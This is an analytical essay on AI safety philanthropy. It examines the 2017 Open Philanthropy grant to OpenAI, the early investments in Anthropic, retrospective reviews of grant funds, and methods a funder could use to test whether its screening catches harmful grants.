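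Some readers of *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* preferred funding circles, in which donors consider projects together without handing all their authority to a fund. A member who sees a danger can explain it before anyone pays, and a member who likes an unusual project can still fund it if the others dislike it. A circle would work better if some members came from outside Anthropic.

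## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

AI safety funders had close ties to AI companies long before Anthropic's employees had shares to donate. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the lab that later built ChatGPT. The grant was a bet on a small chance of a very large success, and it went to an organisation trying to build the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about. People in AI safety still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm.

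### What the funder decided

OpenAI was then a nonprofit, a little over a year old, and most of its work was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

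The funder thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership. A few labs were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and they employed some of the best researchers. Staff thought that only OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind clearly fitted this description. If such labs took safety seriously, safety research would become more respectable and more people could build careers in it. GiveWell's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018) transcribes a talk from that December in which Karnofsky added a practical reason. He said philanthropists rarely have much to offer a company like Google, whereas OpenAI gave them a chance to be involved in something very similar to an industry lab.

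Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It explained that in this field it would invest "a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well, since OpenAI is now one of the world's leading AI companies.

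The funder disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was also one of the two people who approved the funder's grants. Staff talked to people at other AI labs and at safety organisations before deciding, but didn't publish what those people thought.

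Open Philanthropy also didn't publish an estimate of the worst case, although Karnofsky had recommended thinking about one in his essay on hits-based giving a year earlier. It mentioned one danger in OpenAI's early plans: distributing AI widely might make it easier to misuse. But it didn't discuss whether its own money or reputation might speed up AI development. It expected AI progress to be good for society on the whole, which may be why it didn't see a faster pace as an obvious harm.

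Open Philanthropy may have considered the worst case privately, since it said its full thinking on the size of the grant would be too hard to communicate. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation before publication, and a funder is unlikely to be frank about how much damage a new partner could do if that partner will read the draft.

### Money or endorsement?

OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its expected funding, and some people thought Open Philanthropy had bought a board seat cheaply. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely the support of a funder known for caring about AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants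 combined. He worried that newcomers would see one funder supporting both OpenAI and its potential critics and conclude that everyone approved of OpenAI.

One reader objected to Hoffman's argument that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. Another noted that pledged money isn't necessarily available to spend, and that $30 million might be a significant share of what OpenAI could spend in the near future. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because the grant would then expand an organisation he thought increased the danger from AI.

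Although OpenAI could probably have asked its other backers for more money, the $30 million grant seems to have been substantial for an organisation of its size. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. The grant provided $10 million a year, nearly a third of that total.

Because the grant was unrestricted, Open Philanthropy couldn't make sure that any of it paid for safety research. OpenAI had approached the funder about money for such research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the wider partnership. A grant for safety research alone would have been less risky, but it could still have freed other money for making AI more capable. It also might not have come with a board seat.

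The endorsement may have had larger effects than the cash. Critics think the partnership encouraged people who cared about AI safety to work at OpenAI, where some of them helped make its models more powerful. They also think it made the company look safer than it was. One defender of the grant agreed that the staff mattered far more than the money, and guessed that people from effective altruism and similar circles had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. But the defender thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that their presence had probably been good overall because some did safety research and gained influence.

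### Would OpenAI have succeeded anyway?

The main defence of the grant is that OpenAI already existed and had rich backers. Someone who reviewed messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. On this account, the most likely difference is that OpenAI would have needed to raise money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company before 2019. The grant may therefore have delayed OpenAI's shift towards business.

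That doesn't rule out a smaller effect on OpenAI's progress. A critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investments. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, it would have a 63% chance of such a breakthrough, and another $30 million would raise that to 73%. If it had $1 billion, a breakthrough would be almost certain with or without the extra $30 million. So the harm depends on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could use. The person who had reviewed the messages thought the comparison was misleading, because investors often fund a lab for its story and for smaller achievements along the way.

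Defenders also argue that the board seat allowed Karnofsky to advocate for safety. He reportedly encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He served until 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and left when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. His influence is hard to judge because board meetings are private and OpenAI had safety researchers before he arrived.

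Some people thought the grant had succeeded when OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. One reader observed that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's computing power is about 0.06% of what a company would use four years later (0.2 ÷ 4.2⁴). In 2024, OpenAI closed the team responsible for this research.

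In November 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a director who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, voted to remove him. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. Critics of the grant see this as proof that a nonprofit board could never control a company with so much money at stake. A defender replied that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out, so the board's influence wasn't obviously worthless. Another reader blamed the failure to keep the board seat rather than the decision to buy it.

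Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been net-negative, because it had also set some good precedents and seemed more concerned about AI risk than the company that might have taken its place. He treated the grant as a separate question, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He is right to separate them, because whether OpenAI did good or harm overall doesn't settle whether Karnofsky's presence helped.

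### The review that didn't appear

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. When deciding whether to renew the grant, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was helping OpenAI become one.

The funder does not appear to have published such a review. Someone who searched its website and the main effective altruism forum found none, and its grants database listed no later grant to OpenAI. The funder may have made no later grant because it judged the partnership a failure, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI could raise money from investors after 2019, so another grant would have made little difference even if the first had gone well.

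The funder may have reviewed the grant privately. In his December 2017 talk, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would often discuss disappointing grants only among its staff, because publishing too much could damage its programmes and its relationships with grantees. That policy is reasonable for a small research project that produced nothing useful, but it is harder to defend here, because any harm would have fallen on people outside the funder and other philanthropists were about to face similar decisions about AI companies.

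### Four rules a funder could have used

A funder that looked only at *expected value* would have approved the grant if the benefits of the board seat outweighed the harm from speeding up AI. The table shows how much the grant could have sped up AI before the harm cancelled the benefit, again assuming that losing a year of preparation raises the probability of human extinction by one percentage point.

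| Cut in extinction risk from the board seat | Speed-up that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | About 9 hours |
| 0.01 percentage points | About 4 days |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 5 weeks |

If the grant was responsible for 1% of the speed-up that its defender attributed to staff from effective altruism, it brought AI forward by 2 to 11 days. If the board seat cut the risk by 0.01 points, the grant would be good if the speed-up was 2 days and bad if it was 11. To apply this rule in 2017, Open Philanthropy would have needed to know how much Karnofsky could change OpenAI, how many people would follow the funder's lead and work there, and how much a lost week would matter. It had little evidence on any of these.

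Whether the grant meets the requirement of *an acceptable worst case* depends on what the funder compares it with. OpenAI was openly trying to build transformative AI, so the worst case was that it would succeed and lose control of the system. A funder that refused to support any project that might end in extinction would have turned OpenAI down. But OpenAI could also cause that catastrophe without the grant, and perhaps would be more likely to if nobody on its board was worried about it. The funder needed to know whether its support made the worst case more or less likely, and that depended on the same questions that made the expected value so uncertain.

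The rule would still have been useful if it had made the funder look for a safer version of the deal. For example, Open Philanthropy could have paid for safety research only, or made each year's payment depend on OpenAI keeping certain commitments. It could also have asked for the right to choose Karnofsky's successor on the board. OpenAI might have rejected these conditions, but asking for them would have shown how much influence the funder was getting.

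*A veto for any expert who expected harm* would have gone against Karnofsky's wish to let as few people as possible block a grant. The result would also have depended on whom Open Philanthropy asked. Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI, so they were poorly placed to block the grant. Safety organisations had less reason to favour OpenAI, but some wanted money from Open Philanthropy themselves. Hoffman published his objection only after the announcement, and it concerned endorsement and incentives, which technical experts might have missed. If Open Philanthropy had consulted enough people, it would almost certainly have found one who objected, but it would still have needed to work out whether that person was right.

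Only *a ban on funding capability work* would have clearly settled the decision using what the funder knew at the time. Most of OpenAI's research was meant to make AI more capable and the grant was unrestricted, so the funder would have had to refuse. Applying the ban would not have required forecasting OpenAI's success or Karnofsky's influence, and friends of the applicant would have found it hard to argue their way around it. But the funder would have given up influence, so before adopting the ban in 2017, Open Philanthropy would have wanted to know whether a seat at an AI lab was ever worth having. The ban also covers only money, so Karnofsky could still have joined the board unpaid and given OpenAI much the same endorsement.

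### The early investors in Anthropic

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these investments could make money for the investors to spend on AI safety.

Tallinn had already invested in DeepMind and served on its board. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. From the start, he was glad to have a lab like Anthropic that focused on safety, but he worried that another competitor could speed up the race. He didn't join Anthropic's board and argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

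By that 2023 interview, Tallinn thought the plan to steer AI companies from the inside had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

He has since given a different defence of the investment, which doesn't depend on influencing the company. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in his view Anthropic would have got its $124 million without him, perhaps on better terms. His shares also become more valuable when AI progresses quickly, which is when he thinks his philanthropy is needed most. He admits the plan works badly if AI arrives before he can sell the shares.

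The investment has been very successful as a way to raise money. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts Tallinn's reported stake at about $18 billion, which is more than 500 times what SFF recommended in its 2025 round. Yet Tallinn is now more worried than ever. *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026) summarises a BBC interview in which he called for a moratorium on training new models, while people keep using the existing ones. "That process needs to stop," he said of AI training (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

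Moskovitz has also distanced himself from Anthropic, where he was once a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that he wanted Anthropic and all its competitors to slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares into a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they wouldn't profit personally. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that the stake was worth $500 million and that the nonprofit will reinvest the returns. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but whatever the nonprofit supports will still have more money if Anthropic grows faster.

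Investing to fund donations also works only if the investor gets to keep the profits. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, put $500 million into Anthropic through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers.

Some of Tallinn's critics doubt that the first investors were easy to replace. They think Anthropic would have had a harder start if everyone worried about AI safety had refused to support it. The round would have gone ahead without any one of these investors, but together they allowed the founders to avoid relying on venture capitalists who wanted quick profits. Tallinn accepts that his choice tends to match those of Moskovitz and other safety-minded donors, and that it is fair to ask what would happen if they all followed a different policy. He also thinks safety-minded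 investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction, or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn says that worries about signalling approval made him hesitate too, but that it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused. Another critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about an AI company before investing, so that people considering a job there would know what to watch for. Open Philanthropy could have published its concerns about OpenAI before making the grant, with almost no downside.

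### Why the sign is still disputed

People who agree about nearly everything OpenAI did can still disagree about the grant. In one exchange, a defender of the grant said that making the race to build AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an excellent tradeoff, but admitted that the true speed-up was probably much larger. The other person guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was so unsure that a decent argument could change their mind. Over 20 years, 0.001% is less than two hours and 0.1% is about a week. Nobody can measure either effect, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the money or without Karnofsky.

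The consequences are also still unfolding. The grant and the investments will look like some of the best bets in the history of philanthropy if AI safety researchers learn to control very powerful systems partly because OpenAI hired some of them early and Anthropic's shares paid for others. But if the companies lose control of such a system a few months before anyone knows how to make it safe, the same decisions may have helped cause the disaster. Tallinn says this uncertainty about whether a project will help or harm often comes up when SFF's evaluators discuss their grants.

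## What reviews of past grants show

The OpenAI grant is hard to judge partly because it was a single, unusual decision. A funder that makes hundreds of ordinary grants should have a better chance of learning whether its methods work, provided that someone reviews the grants later. Few people have done this, and they mostly asked whether grants had succeeded, not whether any had done harm.

### How many grants succeeded?

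In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked into 28 grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He set aside five grants, totaling $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 after briefly searching Google and two online forums that many grantees use.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
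| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money than to the share of grants. The six grants in the bottom row add a lot of uncertainty. If they all went well, 74% of the grants succeeded. Sempere first assumed that grantees with no online trace had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

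Sempere was a little disappointed by the result, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader thought that a fund with so few failures was taking too little risk. The table can't settle this because it doesn't measure how much good each grant did, and a single grant could account for 99% of the total.

The study also had no category for harm. Sempere asked whether each project had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable. If the engineers' training method had been on the list and every AI company had adopted it, he would probably have put it in the top row. Even if he had searched for harm and found none in the 17 grants he could assess, the true rate of harmful grants could have been as high as 16%. At that rate, a sample of 17 has a 5% chance of including no harmful grants.

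### Can grantmakers predict results?

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers often attach forecasts to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach some milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that grantmakers had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. On the whole, events happened about as often as staff had predicted. The clearest exception was forecasts above 90%. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were only eight.

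Prieto also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's forecasts scored 0.217. Its staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but weren't very good at telling which events would happen. They spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

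Low probabilities matter most for judging harm. Events that staff thought had a 10% chance or less (6% on average) happened 12% of the time. Luck may explain some of that gap, but a similar error about harm would be serious. If the engineers' project has a 20% chance of doing harm instead of 10%, its expected value falls from +10 to −10.

Nobody outside the funder can tell whether staff make this error when they forecast harm. The published examples are mostly about milestones, such as whether a grantee will hire analysts or open offices in more countries. The form includes a prompt for staff to turn their worries into forecasts, so some of the 2,850 forecasts may concern harm, but Prieto doesn't report those separately. The person who made a forecast usually scores it too. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring.

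The Brier score is also a poor way to reward people for noticing rare disasters. If a project has a 1% chance of causing one, a grantmaker who correctly forecasts 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who forecasts 0% can expect 0.01 (lower is better). A grantmaker could ignore every small chance of disaster and score only slightly worse than a colleague who estimated them all correctly.

### Checking the process instead

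An evaluator who can't measure a fund's results can still check how it makes decisions. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, did this in 2023 for the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and recommended both. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and internal discussion.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* says that the LTFF has good applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but should record more and better reasoning for its grants. Poor records make screening for harm harder to check. If a fund doesn't record why it rejected a project, nobody can later tell whether its managers thought the project was dangerous or just poor value.

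Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview's staff had considered possible downsides in almost every internal write-up he could see. The fund's public reports left these downsides out, and he attributed the omission largely to Giving What We Can, which had written the reports. He disclosed as a conflict of interest that Giving What We Can had also started the fund. He checked the results of one older Longview grant and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview forecast.

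This is decent evidence that Longview thought about harm before funding projects, but weak evidence about whether its screen worked. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had thoroughly considered and then not funded. He also noted that experts often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative, so ten days was too short to establish that a grant had done harm.

Giving What We Can didn't cover either fund in its 2025 round, and both are now closing. For 2026, it approached eight candidates in this area and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans more evaluations in early 2027, including one of the LTFF's successor. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy promises a final report on the fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million.

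### Funders reviewing themselves

Most of the reviews from 2025 and 2026 are by funders reviewing their own grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 entries from two rounds of Scott Alexander's grants, totaling about $3 million. Most entries quote the grantees, though some grantees didn't reply. Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying groups, but he wondered whether lobbyists are just better than scientists at sounding successful.

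Alexander also tried to estimate the value of the whole programme. Startups that began with his grants were worth about $50 million, so an early investor with a typical 5% stake would own $2.5 million. About a fifth of the projects were startups, and if the charitable ones did equally well, a similar stake in them would be "worth" $10 million. He treats the estimate only as a sanity check. It couldn't reveal harm, because a startup's market value never falls below zero.

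Some entries show how hard it can be to tell success from failure. One grantee campaigned for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, perhaps to stop any reform, and the rival unexpectedly won. Alexander couldn't say whether his grant had succeeded. Another grantee wanted to influence how the World Health Organization chooses strains for flu vaccines, but gave up, partly because people in the field thought it might put some people off vaccines. A review that compared results with the original plan would count that as a failure, though stopping was probably right.

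Manifund's review was more selective. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Richardson picked three grants he thought were excellent and called his opinions "low-confidence hot takes". The largest was $143,200 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In 2026 Manifund reported that Timaeus had merged with another organisation and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based.

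That argument works if the other grants at worst achieved nothing. Manifund lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, and one big success could easily justify them all. But it might not make up for a very harmful grant. The $160 million also reflects another funder's confidence in Timaeus, and it's too early to say how much safer the research will make AI.

### Which grants did anyone judge harmful?

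Two judgements of harm stand out, though neither identifies specific grants. The first concerns EA Grants, which began in 2017 and was separate from the LTFF. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) published an update by Nicole Ross, who found in her first review that some grants looked exciting and others "raised some concerns". When a reader asked for details, Ross said that some grants had created or deepened risks without much benefit, but she didn't say how many. A more thorough review would have led her to look at effects on young fields such as AI safety, and at hazardous information.

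The second came from grantmakers who had funded a lobbying group that seemed excellent to Alexander. They told him they were worried that the group was net-negative because it took attention away from groups that might have done better. This is the crowding-out harm that the LTFF's managers feared from policy projects.

Both judgements came from people with inside information, and a search of public records would have found neither. Critics of the OpenAI grant have made the same kind of judgement from outside, but the funder never published the review it had promised. So no published review has counted an AI safety grant as harmful, which we would expect either if harm is very rare or if nobody has checked.

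### More grants and fewer explanations

The LTFF made 34 grants in 2020 (about $1.3 million) and 263 in the year to March 2023 (about $9.1 million). In principle, this growth made its screening for harm easier to check. If 2% of a fund's grants do harm, a set of 34 has only a 50% chance of including a harmful one, while a set of 263 should include about five.

However, the fund explained its decisions less as it grew. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal says she stopped requiring detailed public reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A database of grants replaced the reports. She also let some grantees stay private, and 11% of the fund's money from January 2022 to April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly. She thought this gave the fund access to better projects, and that making good grants mattered more than informing outsiders.

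She may be right, but the missing 11% isn't a random sample. Nearly all policy applicants asked for privacy, and the managers were most afraid of doing harm in policy. If, for example, 2% of the publicly reported money and 10% of the unreported money went to harmful projects, the unreported 11% would contain 38% of the harmful spending. The fund's successor plans to include private grants in the totals it publishes each quarter, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Outsiders could then see how much money went to private grants, but not what effects those grants had.

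### The $100,000 video game

People can disagree about a grant even when it is public and plainly harmless. In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to a small company, Lone Pine Games, to make and market a video game about the "stop button problem", how to build an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no sign of the game and thought the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

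The manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. But he thought that most early-stage projects end this way and that a few successes can make up for them. He had also made the grant when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find. Caleb Parikh believed the company had put in the hours it promised.

A second LTFF manager doubted that the game would have helped even if it had been finished. He pointed to another game, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days and conveyed the ideas well, but he knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The first manager knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through that game, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

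Two managers of the same fund disagreed about whether a famous, finished game had achieved anything. They would have found it even harder to agree on whether a grant had sped up AI by a week. The critic had also found numerous other disappointing grants, many of them worse, and called for a thorough review of whether past grants had achieved their aims. A hits-based funder would want such a review to show whether the successes had been large enough to make up for the failures.

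### Counting the hits

In 2016, Wildeford proposed taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and dividing the value of their biggest hits by everything they had spent. This would avoid the survivorship bias in Karnofsky's list of famous successes, because the total would include money spent on failures.

In 2017 he and a colleague planned a more detailed version. They would sort the twenty largest funders of foreign aid by whether they leaned towards hits or proven programmes, choose the five largest of each kind, and select four large grants made by each. They would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had funded them. They estimated that the work would take 70 hours and raised the payment from $1,500 to $2,000. That August, Wildeford reported that the project wasn't feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the rest had few from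 before 2000.

AI safety funders have much better records. But the first version of the study would have counted only hits and money, so a foundation that caused a disaster would have scored the same as one that wasted an equal sum. The 40-grant version could have detected some harm, though half of its grants were to be ones that looked likely to have had the most impact. Neither version included projects that a foundation had refused, which are essential for testing a screen for harm.

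### How to test a screen

A screen works if the projects it stops are more harmful than the ones it lets through. Usually nobody can check this, because a project that gets no money doesn't happen. The exceptions are projects that one funder rejects and another funds. Linch's false alarm is a single example, in which another funder supported the application without any apparent problems.

A larger study could work like this:

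1. The fund records its reason for every refusal at the time, separating possible harm from poor value.
2. Researchers find out which refused projects went ahead with other money.
3. After about five years, assessors judge those projects and the ones the fund accepted, without knowing which are which. They look for harm as well as success, and use criteria that they wrote down in advance.

Suppose a fund accepts 263 applications and refuses 615, as the LTFF did in the year to March 2023, and assessors later find that 2% of the accepted projects did harm and 4% were hits. Among the refused projects that went ahead anyway, they find that 6% did harm and 1% were hits. If the refused projects that didn't go ahead would have turned out similarly, refusing all 615 would have stopped 37 of 42 harmful projects (88%) and 6 of 17 hits (37%). Refusing the same number of applications at random would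 have stopped about 70% of each, so the fund's screening is better than chance.

The estimate would still be biased. The second funder presumably chose the refused projects that looked best, so the rest may be more dangerous. Some applicants will also have fixed a problem after the first refusal. Approving a few refused projects at random would remove these biases. A fund could do this with speculative projects, but it shouldn't do it with ones it thinks are dangerous.

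The bigger difficulty is sample size. If the true rates of harm in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, a study needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

projects in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

| Harmful among refused projects | Harmful among accepted projects | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
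| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

The LTFF made just over 820 grants in total. If a fifth of the 615 projects refused in one year found money elsewhere, a study of that year could reliably detect a difference between harm rates of 10% and 2%, but not a much smaller one. A fund could use such a study to check whether its screen stops common, moderate harms such as a botched advocacy campaign.

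A review of 820 past grants would provide very little evidence about rare disasters, which may account for most of the expected harm. If each grant has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster, there is a 19% chance that none of the 820 would cause one, and even a perfect review would then find nothing. Researchers would need about 1,500 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. If the chance per grant were 1 in 20,000, they would need about 60,000.

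Funders could pool their records to get a larger sample. Lightcone Commons makes this easier, since the LTFF has shared almost all its applications with the platform, with applicants' consent, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Researchers could also count warning signs that are more common than disasters, such as AI companies adopting a grantee's method or relying on a safety test that later proves flawed.

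A fund could also test its managers by mixing invented applications in with the real ones, some with a hidden danger and some without. If the managers caught 35 of 50 dangerous applications, their true detection rate would probably be between 56% and 81%. The fund would have this estimate in months instead of years, and no dangerous project would have to go ahead. The test would only cover dangers that its designers had already thought of, but a fund that missed many of those would have good reason to distrust its screening.
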